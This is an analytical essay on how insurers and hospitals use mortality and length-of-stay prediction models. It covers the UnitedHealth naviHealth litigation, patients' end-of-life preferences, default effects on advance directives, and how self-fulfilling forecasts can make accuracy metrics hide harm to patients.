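Ross and Herman describe Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020. Her doctor told her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks, but the algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted date, when she still needed a mechanical lift to move. She stayed for almost three months, at a cost of nearly $40,000, before a judge ruled that the insurer should pay. NaviHealth told STAT that it doesn't use the tool to decide coverage, only to guide families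 and caregivers on what the patient may need.

Patients' families sued in November 2023, and their complaint is the source of the widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, explains that 90% is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The people who appeal probably have the strongest cases, so the figure is weak evidence about the other 9,980 denials. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites internal documents showing that naviHealth wanted stays within 1% of the predicted length in 2023 and that staff who missed this target risked discipline. If so, the prediction was in effect an instruction to staff, even if a person signed each denial.

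The judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the tool's development goals and on whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company also had to produce any projections it made, when it bought naviHealth, of savings on this kind of care, and records of how it evaluated and paid the relevant staff. It can keep the source code private.

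Documents like those could show what an institution wanted from a model, but none of the hospital cases has produced a comparable set. In August 2026, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defense (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). The court has not decided whether the tool determined coverage. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the families until December 31, 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

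## How often seriously ill patients receive the care they want

Many seriously ill people say they would put comfort first, but a sizable minority want as much time as possible, and others don't know. Their answers also depend on when and how someone asks. A hospital that gains when patients have less treatment could therefore harm some of them, though it would do little harm to those who want less.

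### What patients say they want

UCLA's *Many patients with advanced cancer feel their treatment is not aligned* describes a 2025 study led by the oncologist Manan Shah. The study used a survey in which 1,100 people with serious illnesses, including 231 with advanced cancer, were asked which kind of care they preferred and which they thought they were getting.

| | Advanced cancer | Other serious illnesses |
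|---|---|---|
| Prefer care aimed at longer life | about 25% | about 25% |
| Prefer care aimed at comfort | about 49% | about 49% |
| Think their care is aimed at longer life | 51% | 35% |
| Think their care is aimed at comfort | 19% | 28% |
| Of those who prefer comfort, think their care is aimed at longer life | 37% | 19% |

Patients with cancer were no more likely than the others to want life-extending treatment, but they were more likely to think they were getting it. About 18% of patients with cancer (0.49 × 0.37), or roughly 42 people, wanted care focused on comfort but reported getting treatment aimed at longer life. These patients might well have welcomed a reminder that led their oncologist to ask what they wanted.

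These answers show what patients believed about their treatment, which may not be what their doctors intended. Anne Walling, the study's senior author, points out that newer cancer treatments can often both extend life and improve its quality. Most of the patients were also not close to death. Among those who reported receiving life-extending treatment, 24% died within two years, compared with 15% of those who reported comfort care, a difference that could be due to chance.

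Patients on dialysis gave similar answers. In *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation Among Patients*, 48% of 933 patients said they would value comfort, 19% said longer life, and 32% were unsure. A clinician who asks an unsure patient about their goals is helping them form a preference as much as learning what it is.

Some patients also want to save money. *Goals of Care Among Patients With Advanced Cancer and Their Family Caregivers* (Ozdemir, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2024) studied 210 pairs of patients and caregivers and found that 28% of patients leaned toward containing costs, compared with 17% of caregivers. A patient who declines treatment to protect the family's savings is following their own goal, even if an insurer saves money too.

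Comfort is the most common stated preference, but a hospital that assumed everyone wanted it would be wrong about at least a quarter of patients in the UCLA survey. *Population Preferences for Treatment in Life-Limiting Illness* found similarly divided views about advanced cancer and warns that a single aim, such as more palliative referrals, would overlook what individual patients want.

### States that patients rate as worse than death

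In 2015 and 2016, Emily Rubin and colleagues asked 180 seriously ill inpatients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania to rate various states of health on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death", as Rubin explains in CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*. According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, 69% rated being incontinent as equal to or worse than death, 67% said the same of depending on a breathing tube, and 54% of needing care around the clock. But more than 70% thought living in a wheelchair would be somewhat or much better than death.

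The Pennsylvania Gazette reports that none of these patients had any limit on life-sustaining treatment in their records. Most of them weren't in the states they feared, so this doesn't prove that their care conflicted with their wishes. But if one of them had become permanently dependent on a ventilator, the doctors would have found no instruction in the record to stop.

Rubin warns against taking the ratings literally. People who think about one impairment in isolation tend to exaggerate its effect on their lives, and they often adapt to conditions they once thought unbearable. In later interviews with 29 seriously ill older adults (SAGE Palliative Medicine, 2022), the states they considered worse than death most often involved being a burden to loved ones and being unable to maintain human connections. Someone who rates relying on a breathing machine as worse than death might therefore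 accept one if they could still enjoy their family's company.

Going through intensive care doesn't always make it seem more bearable. One former patient quoted in *Intensive care decision‐making, survival and dying well* said no money in the world would make them repeat "that five or six days".

A mortality model can't help match care to what patients want, because it counts survival at home and survival on a ventilator as the same outcome. Two patients with the same predicted risk of death may have very different lives if they survive, and many patients care more about what their life would be like than about the risk.

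### How goals change as patients get sicker

The review *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* found that most older patients with several illnesses would accept treatments such as CPR or a ventilator in their present health. Fewer would accept them when asked to imagine being terminally ill.

The wish to live longer also seems less stable than other wishes. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* surveyed frail older people up to three times over 24 weeks. Only 61% answered consistently about whether extending life was important to them, compared with 86% for comfort.

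*Classification of Documented Goals of Care Among Hospitalized Patients* (Auriemma, Song and colleagues, 2024) examined the records of 109 Penn inpatients whose risk of dying within six months was at least 50%, according to a mortality model. The records contained 338 discussions about goals, involving 85 of the patients. At the first recorded discussion, 37 patients wanted to live as long as possible, 28 wanted to maintain or improve their physical or mental function, and three put comfort first. The goals of the other 17 were unclear.

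Of the 77 patients with more than one discussion, 66 later had a different goal on record, including 49 whose goal became comfort. Some of these changes may only reflect better notes, since 16 of the patients started with an unclear goal. Clinicians may also stop asking once a patient chooses comfort, which would make comfort the last recorded goal more often. Still, the shift is large, and it makes sense that people would stop aiming to live longer as treatment stops working.

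Ozdemir and colleagues found no significant change in goals as their patients approached death, so the shift is not universal. The Penn records suggest that a hospital can't assume high-risk patients already want less treatment, because many want every available treatment when a clinician first asks.

### How a form can change the answer

Some answers depend on the wording of the question. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 132 outpatients with incurable lung and chest diseases to one of three advance directives. All three were real legal documents offering the same options. One had an X already marking comfort as the patient's goal, another had an X marking longer life, and the third had nothing marked. Patients could cross out the marked choice and pick another.

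Halpern, Small and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days*, repeated the experiment with more patients at 20 clinics in Pennsylvania. In both trials, the form changed what patients chose:

| Form | Chose comfort, 2013 trial | Chose comfort, 2020 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort already marked | 77% | 63.5% |
| Nothing marked | 61% | 49.5% |
| Longer life already marked | 43% | 37.5% |

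Assuming no patient reacted against the marked option by choosing the opposite, 43% of patients in the 2013 trial would have chosen comfort on any of the forms and 23% would not have chosen it on any. For the remaining 34%, the choice depended on the form. That share was 26% in the 2020 trial. These figures cover only patients who returned a completed form, 94 in the first trial and 264 in the second.

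Most of the seriously ill patients would apparently have given the same answer whichever form they got. The 2013 paper's conclusion that many such patients lack deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care fits perhaps a quarter to a third of them.

Defaults had a similar effect on Chinese cancer patients in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*. About 33% chose life-extending care when comfort care was preselected, compared with 66% when life-extending care was preselected.

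Patients' overall goals were also a poor guide to which treatments they would refuse. In the 2013 trial, 77% of patients whose form had comfort preselected kept that goal, but only 42% declined CPR, even though that choice was also preselected. At least 35% of these patients chose comfort without refusing CPR. Some may have misunderstood what CPR involves, while others may have wanted comfort in general but also one attempt at resuscitation. A doctor who wrote a do-not-resuscitate order because a patient chose comfort would often have gone against what the patient had put on the form.

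The different answers had no detectable effect on later care. Over a median of 18 months in the 2020 trial, the three groups had similar inpatient costs and similar numbers of intensive care admissions and days outside the hospital. This is weak evidence that forms don't matter, because many patients never returned theirs. Among everyone assigned to a form, 34% of those given the comfort default chose comfort, compared with 22% of those given the life-extending default, and this gap might be too small to show up in the groups' care. But the trial doesn't support the fear that a hospital could cut its spending just by changing the default on a form.

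### Whether a prompted answer is the patient's own

In the 2013 trial, a researcher phoned patients after they had returned their forms, explained the influence of the pre-marked boxes and offered them a chance to change their answers. Only two of 95 wanted to reconsider, and neither changed their choices about care. But patients whose forms had opposite choices marked were equally satisfied with their planning, so their satisfaction can't show that they would have given the same answers without the pre-marked boxes.

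Halpern and colleagues reply that there is no neutral way to ask patients what care they want. "Five Wishes", a widely used advance directive, lists life support as the first option, and patients who leave no instructions tend to get life-extending treatment. If any outside influence meant that an answer was not the patient's own, hardly any answers about end-of-life care would qualify.

A more practical test is for the clinician to ask again a few days later, putting the options in the other order and describing what each would involve. A patient who still chooses comfort probably wants it. If the answer changes, the patient is undecided, and the clinician should record that instead of the latest answer.

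Penn's reminders did not preselect an answer for patients, and a good conversation lets patients explain themselves in a way a form does not. But a clinician who has just seen a patient's name on a list of people likely to die may mention comfort care first or describe it more warmly. The default trials can't show how strong that effect would be in a conversation, but they do show that many patients' choices can be shifted in either direction without anyone overriding them. A hospital that gains from one answer has a reason to be less careful about how staff ask.

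### Comparing care with recorded goals

Goal-concordant care is care that matches a patient's stated goals. In *Measuring Goal-Concordant Care Using Electronic Clinical Notes*, Auriemma, Song and colleagues (2025) measured it in the same 109 Penn patients, following each for six months after admission or until death.

The researchers divided each patient's care into periods. The first began at admission, and a new one began whenever a clinician recorded another discussion about goals. Two clinicians then read the notes from each period, with the discussions about goals removed, and judged whether the care had mainly aimed at longer life, function or comfort. The researchers compared that judgement with the patient's most recent recorded goal.

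Of 398 periods, care matched the goal in 198 (50%) and didn't match in 74 (19%). The researchers could not judge the other 126 (32%), usually because the goal was unclear or not recorded. The true rate could be anywhere from 50%, if care matched in none of those 126, to 81%, if it matched in all of them. Among the periods the researchers could judge, care matched in 73%.

An earlier version of the paper, *Leveraging the electronic health record to identify delivery of goal-concordant care* (2024), reported 88 mismatches and 112 uncertain periods. The 14 periods later reclassified from mismatched to uncertain are probably those in which the patient's goal was clear but the purpose of the care wasn't. Counting them as mismatches made the mismatch rate 22% instead of 19%.

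Mismatches were most common when the patient's goal was function (35% of periods), followed by comfort (22%) and longer life (19%). The comfort and longer-life figures each represent 18 periods. Patients who wanted to live as long as possible therefore had care aimed at something else about as often as patients who wanted comfort. In the UCLA survey, by contrast, the reported mismatch was toward too much treatment.

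The categories may explain part of the problem with function. The same treatment can serve both function and longer life, and when reviewers couldn't tell which it was for, they could use the patient's resuscitation status to decide. But the earlier version of the paper also suggests a real gap in care. Hospitals have standard sets of orders for comfort care, while goals about function get less attention. A patient who mainly wants to get back to work may need months of rehabilitation, and clinicians could miss that if they offer a choice between more time and more comfort.

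The method also counts every period equally, whatever its length. The median period lasted seven days, but a quarter lasted 115 days or more. A patient with two days of matching care followed by 115 days of mismatched care would score 50%.

Among patients who saw a palliative care team, 44% had care that matched their goals in at least three quarters of periods, compared with 14% of other patients. Better care may explain some of this difference, but better notes may too, because palliative teams write down goals and periods without a clear goal lower a patient's score. Patients with metastatic cancer were more likely to have a high score and also more likely to have at least one mismatch, as one would expect if fuller records made both matches and mismatches easier to see.

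Of the 50 patients who died during the study, 42 were receiving care that matched their latest recorded goal, and three were not. Many had probably changed their goal to comfort before they died. The records can't show how many chose this themselves and how many agreed to a plan their doctors proposed.

### Different measures of the same care

Asking patients or their families avoids some of the problems with records, but researchers disagree about what to ask. Chua, Berler and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Centered Measures of Goal Concordance in Geriatrics and Palliative Care*, reviewed 63 studies and found 44 measures. The most common approach is to ask what the patient's goal was and how far the patient achieved it. Other approaches are to compare the goal with the treatment the patient received, or to ask how well the treatment followed the patient's wishes. Some measures include no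 question about what the goal was.

These approaches can give opposite results for the same person. Suppose a woman wants to be comfortable at the end of her life, enters hospice and dies in pain. Her care counts as a success if we compare her goal with her treatment, because hospice aims at comfort, but as a failure if we measure whether she achieved her goal. A hospital that counts hospice referrals as care that matches patients' goals uses a cruder version of the first approach.

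Patients and their records can disagree about whether a conversation took place. In *Efficacy of a Communication-Priming Intervention on Documented Goals-of-Care Discussions*, a randomized trial of prompts in hospitals, 128 patients or surrogates reported whether they had discussed goals of care since admission. Their answers matched the records only 54% of the time, barely better than chance (kappa 0.10). Some people may have forgotten a conversation or not recognized it as one. Either way, a documented conversation is weak evidence that a patient felt anyone had asked what care they wanted.

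### Whether conversations and planning help

In 2019, Rachelle Bernacki and colleagues published the earlier trial of the conversation guide, which tested the Serious Illness Care Program in cancer clinics. The trial did not show that patients' care matched their goals any better. Chua and colleagues classify it as having patients choose goals from a list and then assessing how far they achieved them. That is a demanding test, because a good conversation can't guarantee that someone with advanced cancer will live to see a wedding or be free of pain.

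Measurement errors also make real improvements harder to detect. Suppose a program raises the share of patients whose care matches their goals from 60% to 70%, but the measure misclassifies one in five patients whose care matches and one in five whose care doesn't. The measured share would rise only from 56% to 62%, and a trial would need about three times as many patients to detect the change. A smaller trial that found no clear improvement would therefore leave open whether the program improves the match.

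In 2021, three palliative care physicians, Sean Morrison, Diane Meier and Robert Arnold, started a wider dispute with a *JAMA* commentary, *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* They argued that decades of research had not shown that advance care planning leads to care that matches patients' goals. Arnold had also worked on the 2013 trial of default options.

Morrison, Meier and Arnold argue that planning ahead works only if many steps all succeed. Patients have to foresee what they will want in a situation they have never experienced, and their wishes must not change. Someone has to record those wishes, and later clinicians have to find them and apply them to a decision they may not fit. If there were five independent steps and each succeeded 80% of the time, planning would work for only about a third of patients (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They would rather prepare clinicians and surrogates to make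 good decisions when the need arises.

The 2020 trial of defaults fits their argument, since patients who gave different instructions received much the same care. SUPPORT also fits it, since forecasts and a trained nurse changed almost nothing.

Defenders of advance care planning replied that it can prepare patients and families for hard decisions even if it doesn't settle them in advance. In American studies cited in the 2013 paper on defaults, people with advance directives more often received care consistent with their preferences. But those studies were observational, and people who complete a directive may also be better at getting doctors to listen.

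Another reply is that "advance care planning" covers too many activities to be judged as one. Prigerson, Viola and colleagues (2023), in *Advance care planning (ACP) to promote receipt of value-concordant care*, followed 278 patients with metastatic cancer until they died. They examined do-not-resuscitate orders, the naming of a healthcare proxy and discussions with doctors, separately and in combination, and found that the results varied with what patients wanted. This matters for mortality flags because a do-not-resuscitate order can help a patient who wants comfort avoid unwanted treatment but does nothing for one who wants more time.

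The two sides disagree less about conversations on current treatment. Penn's reminders went out on the morning of a clinic visit, when an oncologist might be about to order another round of chemotherapy, so the patient could discuss an actual choice. Stanford's flag recommends advance care planning, which may concern decisions months away, and the critics' objections apply more strongly to such planning. A hospital could meet some of those objections by using the first conversation to name a surrogate and learn what the patient values, then asking again when there is a treatment to accept or refuse.

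## Whether a hospital's own measurements would reveal a conflict

Finding out whether care matched a patient's goals is slow and uncertain, so hospitals mostly check the model's accuracy and count notes, consultations, days and dollars, which are easier to measure. A hospital could do well on all of these measures while giving some patients less treatment than they wanted.

### What accuracy measures compare

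Discrimination is how consistently a model gives higher probabilities of death to patients who die than to patients who survive. Calibration is how closely its probabilities match the share of patients who die. A model can be good at one and bad at the other, as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. For example, dividing every probability by 100 would ruin a model's calibration but leave its discrimination unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order.

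Both measures compare predictions with deaths, and neither reflects what staff did after a flag. One hospital might ask every flagged patient what they want, while another sends them all to hospice. If the same patients die within the year, the two hospitals will report identical accuracy.

Van Calster and colleagues warn that good discrimination and calibration can't show whether a hospital should use a model. They recommend also reporting a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts a penalty for false positives. But the decision threshold determines the size of that penalty, so a hospital that set its threshold to save money would only be testing whether the model served that goal.

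### How a forecast can make itself come true

Accuracy figures can be misleading if the forecast affects who dies. A doctor who believes a patient will die may give less treatment, and when the patient dies, the record shows a correct prediction. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such a prophecy "transformative" if the patient would otherwise have lived, and "operative" if the patient would have died anyway and acting on the forecast changed only how.

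Suppose a model predicts that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of dying. With full treatment, 60 would die, but doctors limit treatment because of the forecast, and 80 die. The forecast looks perfectly calibrated, although 20 of those patients died because doctors acted on it. The hospital can't tell from its records which 20 of the 80 would have lived with full treatment.

Discrimination can improve as well. Suppose the hospital also has 100 unflagged patients. Their treatment doesn't change, and 20 of them die. The last column gives the chance that the flag ranks a patient who dies above one who survives, counting ties as half.

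| What follows a flag | Deaths among flagged | Deaths among unflagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment, as before | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Less treatment | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Extra treatment that works | 40 | 20 | 0.62 |

A hospital that monitored only discrimination would consider the program that killed 20 people a success and might shut down the one that saved 20.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove when this happens in a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumor is growing fast. Before the model arrived, the hospital treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards it treats only patients on one side of a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups and the hospital reserves it for those with the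 better outlook, discrimination can't fall. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the patients who lose the treatment are worse off.

In one example, a cancer center wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects, so it reserves the treatment for patients the model expects to live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withdraws it from the patients it would have helped. Those patients die sooner, which makes the model better at separating them from the patients with slow-growing tumors.

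Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and their models use hundreds of features. The proof doesn't establish how often such harm occurs, but it shows that a hospital can't rule out harm by checking that a model still discriminates well, no matter how accurate the model was on past patients.

The researchers also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either deployment did not change which patients got the treatment, or the change made no difference to the predicted outcome. In the invented example, a forecast of 80% would have failed a check on earlier patients, 60% of whom died. It would have passed both checks only if doctors had already been limiting treatment for patients like these. In that case, the model would not have caused the 20 deaths, but it would have made limiting treatment look justified.

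Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model that passes both checks useless for treatment decisions. That is right when the aim is to prevent the predicted outcome, but it doesn't apply to a conversation about goals, which may determine whether the patient spends the last month at home even if it doesn't change the date of death.

Retraining a model on outcomes it has influenced can make the problem last. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. Stem-cell transplant recipients with severe lung failure might fall below that line. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, nobody would notice, because none of them would be receiving it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less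 weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, but a hospital can only do that if it has recorded which outcomes were affected.

### Tools that only prompt a conversation

A flag that leads only to a conversation is less likely to cause the death it predicts. For it to do so, the clinician has to convey the forecast, the patient or family has to accept it, and treatment has to stop. The treatment must also have been capable of keeping the patient alive beyond the period the model covers, which another round of chemotherapy in the last weeks of life may not be. But a yes-or-no outcome can also hide harm. If a patient dies in the second month instead of the fifth, the outcome in a six-month model is the same.

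*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that when a patient is in a coma after cardiac arrest, most families in the United States continue life support if the doctor sees a good chance of recovery and choose to withdraw it if the doctor sees none. A forecast can therefore shape the decision even though the family makes it.

A do-not-resuscitate order can also limit care in ways the family didn't agree to. The order should affect only what happens if the heart stops. *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose*, a study of patients with bleeding in the brain, found that those with early orders got less aggressive supportive care overall. Doctors may have written the orders for patients who were sicker in ways the study didn't measure, so the orders may not explain the whole difference.

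### Evidence from intensive care

The best evidence of self-fulfilling forecasts comes from patients with severe brain injuries. As many as 70% of deaths after acute brain injury follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, according to *Burying our mistakes*.

Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues (2015), in *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage*, followed 109 patients with bleeding in the brain at five US hospitals. Each was to receive full treatment, with no do-not-resuscitate order, for at least five days. A widely used score predicted that 50% would die within 30 days, but 20.2% did. The score greatly overstated their risk, although patients with higher scores were still more likely to die.

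Early limits on treatment probably explain only part of that gap. The score was more than ten years old, and intensive care had improved since then. The study also excluded 148 patients with early do-not-resuscitate orders, who were older and less conscious on arrival. After 90 days, 30% of patients could at least walk unaided, but 21.5% were bedridden and needed help with everything, a state that many seriously ill people rate as no better than death. Whether full treatment served these patients depends on what each of them would have accepted.

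*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger group of cases, 2,391 comatose patients at one center. Nobody could know whether 1,431 of them would have recovered, because they died after staff withdrew life support, or died from organ failure or another arrest when staff may have limited treatment. The researchers asked 38 experts to estimate each patient's chance of waking and leaving the hospital alive if life support had continued.

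At least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more in 64% of these cases, but at 10% or more in only 14%. Many patients may therefore have lost a small chance, and a few a substantial one. The estimates are uncertain because the experts often disagreed and knew that the patients had died. They also took 1,032 hours of expert time, or roughly 40 minutes per case, which few hospitals could spare for routine monitoring.

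Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used these expert estimates to test prediction models. Models with similar discrimination among patients whose outcomes were known could give very different probabilities for the rest, who made up 57% of the patients. An ordinary accuracy test would have left these patients out or counted them all as bad outcomes, whether or not they could have recovered.

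Research on head injuries also suggests that doctors withdraw life support too early from some patients. Mass General Brigham's *Study Reveals Patients with Brain Injuries Who Died After Withdrawal of Life* (2024) describes a study that compared patients whose life support was withdrawn with similar patients whose life support continued. Among the survivors whose life support continued, more than 40% regained at least some independence. In UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026), the lead researcher says that patients who recover well often don't follow commands until almost two weeks after the injury, but doctors often withdraw life support within three days.

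Some predictions of a poor outcome prove accurate even when doctors wait before withdrawing life support. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest. They excluded anyone whose life support ended in the first four weeks. In the first week, five of 29 patients who later did well had lost their pupil and corneal reflexes, so relying on that sign alone could have led doctors to withdraw their life support. But no patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome a year later. Only 33 patients did well, so two or more bad signs could still wrongly predict a poor outcome for close to one in ten patients who would do well. Families and doctors also knew the test results when making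 decisions after the fourth week.

These studies give good reason to worry about early withdrawal based on a single forecast, and less reason when several repeated tests agree. None of them tested a flag that prompts a conversation with a patient who can speak.

### What City of Hope's accuracy figures measured

Even when an alert has no effect on who dies, its measured accuracy depends on how staff work. City of Hope, a cancer center in Southern California, uses a model that predicts death within 90 days. If a hospitalized patient's risk is above the threshold and the patient has no advance directive, an alert appears when a clinical social worker opens the chart.

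In the alert's first eight months, 44.1% of the patients it flagged died within 90 days (its precision), and it flagged 34% of the patients who died (its recall). The model on its own had lower precision (38%) and higher recall (48.5%). The results differed because social workers had time to open only about 61% of the flagged charts and prioritized the sickest patients.

City of Hope's figures imply that the model flagged about 790 of 6,324 hospital stays. Social workers opened the charts for about 480 of these, and about 210 of those patients died within 90 days. Of the roughly 310 patients whose charts they did not open, about 90 (29%) died in the same period. If the hospital hired more social workers, the alert's recall would probably rise and its precision would probably fall, with no change to the model.

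Counts of what staff did were misleading too. Another City of Hope alert offered clinicians an order for a palliative care consultation. Clinicians often accepted the order but lost it when they closed the chart without signing. Someone looking only at the number of consultations might have concluded that clinicians disagreed with the model. Social workers often clicked "I am not the assigned CSW" just to get past the alert and read the chart, and that click silenced the alert for them for seven days. The project team learned of this because the social workers reported it.

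The alert's precision falls when a flagged patient lives another year, even if the patient was glad to complete a directive, and rises when a flagged patient dies after signing one under pressure. City of Hope surveyed the social workers about the alert, and 65% said it helped them decide whom to approach. The published evaluation includes no survey of patients.

### Measures that could expose a conflict

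Hospitals and researchers typically report measures like the first four below. The other three would be more likely to reveal that a program was working against some patients.

| Measure | Likely result if staff steer patients away from treatment they want | Main cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Notes filed | Rises | Cheap, but misses unrecorded talks and rewards paperwork |
| Palliative consultations | Rises | Cheap, but depends on staffing and software |
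| Length of stay | Falls | Cheap, but earlier deaths also shorten stays |
| Spending | Falls | Needs billing or claims data, and a payer's saving may be a hospital's loss |
| Patients' reports of whether care matched their goals | Falls, unless steering also changed their stated goals | Interviews take time, and the sickest patients often can't answer |
| Treatment given to patients who wanted more | Falls | Someone must record goals before the flag appears, and the group is small |
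| Comparison with patients whose flags the hospital withholds at random | Less treatment where clinicians see the flag, even for patients who want more | Needs many patients, and some miss a useful prompt |

Manz and colleagues acknowledge that Penn's trial didn't measure patients' mental health, quality of life or distress.

Asking patients whether their care matched their goals is the most direct approach, but an average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose 75 of 100 flagged patients want comfort and 25 want to live as long as possible. Before a program starts, 45 of the first group and 20 of the second get the care they want, or 65% overall. Afterwards, 60 of the first group and 12 of the second do, or 72% overall. The hospital could report an improvement even though the share of the second group getting the care they want fell from 80% to 48%.

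The hospital would therefore have to report results separately for patients who wanted more treatment. It would also have to ask patients about their goals before clinicians saw the flag, because a patient whose doctor talked them into hospice may sincerely say that hospice was their goal. Stanford had about 138 flagged stays a month, so a 20-minute interview for each would take about 46 hours a month. The interviews might also change care by prompting patients to discuss their goals with their doctors. Relatives would have to answer for patients who can't speak, and they are often wrong about what the patient wants.

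Randomly withholding the flag would show what the flag changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial in which some caregivers, chosen at random, see the predictions and others don't. Randomizing caregivers works better than randomizing patients here, because clinicians who get reminders about some patients may start treating others differently, as seems to have happened at Penn. But a hospital has far fewer clinicians than patients, so the results are less precise. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, US and European regulators haven't asked for anything like this, and their plans for monitoring such software center on predictive accuracy.

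Withholding a flag could deny a patient a conversation they need, especially where staff would otherwise have time to talk to everyone flagged. At City of Hope, social workers were already missing about four in ten flagged patients for lack of time, so choosing at random whom to miss would not reduce the number of conversations. The drawback is that staff could no longer put the sickest patients first.

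The number of patients is a harder problem. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose detecting self-fulfilling predictions by assigning predictions at random, which would be hard to defend for dying patients. But their formula for the minimum number of patients per group also works for withheld flags:

N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2d²)

Here s is the sum of the two groups' rates of an outcome such as death, and d is the difference between them. If 60% die in one group and 80% in the other, 41 patients per group are enough. If the rates are 60% and 62%, each group needs about 4,600. A study of this minimum size would still miss a real effect about half the time, and reaching the usual 80% chance of detection takes roughly twice as many patients.

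The share of deceased Penn patients who had received late cancer treatment fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size would require about 1,500 deaths per group. If only a quarter of patients wanted to live as long as possible, testing for the same fall among them would take about 6,000 deaths per group, more than eight times as many in total as Penn recorded in 40 weeks. Randomizing by clinician would raise the number further. Hospitals could detect a larger harm sooner, but most would have to pool their results to find a modest one, and they would first have to agree on how to ask patients what they want.

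## Who chooses what the model is for

Before a hospital collects measures like these, someone has to decide what counts as success, and for whom. In a study published in 2023, Stanford researchers interviewed 17 people about the use of one mortality model for advance care planning. They were designers of the model, clinicians who used it, administrators and patients. The researchers found five "values-collisions", which are choices with ethical consequences on which these groups disagreed. The sample was too small to show how common each opinion is.

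### Five disagreements about one model

The people interviewed disagreed about the workflow for patients near the end of life, including how staff should introduce the model's output. In Stanford's published design, all staff see the same flag and follow a set routine for each flagged patient, whether or not they agree with the prediction. The designers chose this because Li and colleagues found that nurses, therapists and other staff who disagreed with doctors about a patient's risk often didn't feel able to act. The routine lets a therapist start a conversation that a doctor keeps putting off. It also gives less weight to the judgment of a doctor who knows the patient would hate that conversation, although Stanford's low target for conversations left staff free to choose among flagged patients.

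Another dispute was over who should receive the predictions. If every member of the care team sees the flag, someone is more likely to ask the patient what they want. But a physical therapist may then know a forecast the patient has never heard, and might let it affect how hard they push for rehabilitation.

They also disagreed about how to weigh benefits against harms. Stanford's designers asked a focus group of clinicians a similar question when they set the threshold for their other system, which predicts sudden deterioration. Most said they would want an alert if a patient had a one in five chance of a crisis, even though the system would miss four out of five crises. A hospital could ask patients whether they would want staff to raise the subject after a mortality flag if 40 of every 100 people flagged would still be alive a year later.

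Another disagreement was whether designers owe patients and clinicians a fiduciary duty, which would require designers to put their interests first, as a doctor must with a patient. The argument for this duty is that designers make choices that nobody at the bedside can inspect. A doctor who sees only a flag can't tell that a shortage of palliative staff helped determine what the model predicts. However, designers never meet the patients, and they can't put both patients and clinicians first when the two want different things. Designers might find it easier to keep a narrower promise to say what they have tested, report any harm they find and object if the hospital uses the model for another purpose.

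The people interviewed disagreed about whether to protect early research on the model from outside pressure, such as news coverage. A frightening news story could lead patients to refuse conversations and doctors to ignore flags, which would spoil the study. But patients are flagged during the study, before its results can show whether the model is good for them.

### What the designers did about them

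The design team responded with three priorities. They would look for other ways to fit the model into the workflow. They would make clear that they had evaluated its predictions only for finding patients who need advance care planning, not for other purposes related to death. And they would shield the research from scrutiny until they had finished studying its effects on chosen outcomes.

The change to the workflow helps anyone who disliked the existing arrangement, which could include clinicians as well as patients. But the hospital would still use the model in some form, so the change does nothing for anyone who opposed using it at all.

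The clarification about purpose probably helps patients most, because it gives a doctor or a family grounds to object if someone uses the flag to decide who gets an intensive care bed. However, it only describes what the team tested and doesn't forbid other uses of the score. Steven Lin, a Stanford physician, told Public Radio East's *Smarter health* (2022) that advance care planning was "one potential use case" for the prediction. That is a fair description, since a general forecast of death can have many uses, and so a statement of what the team has tested may soon be out of date.

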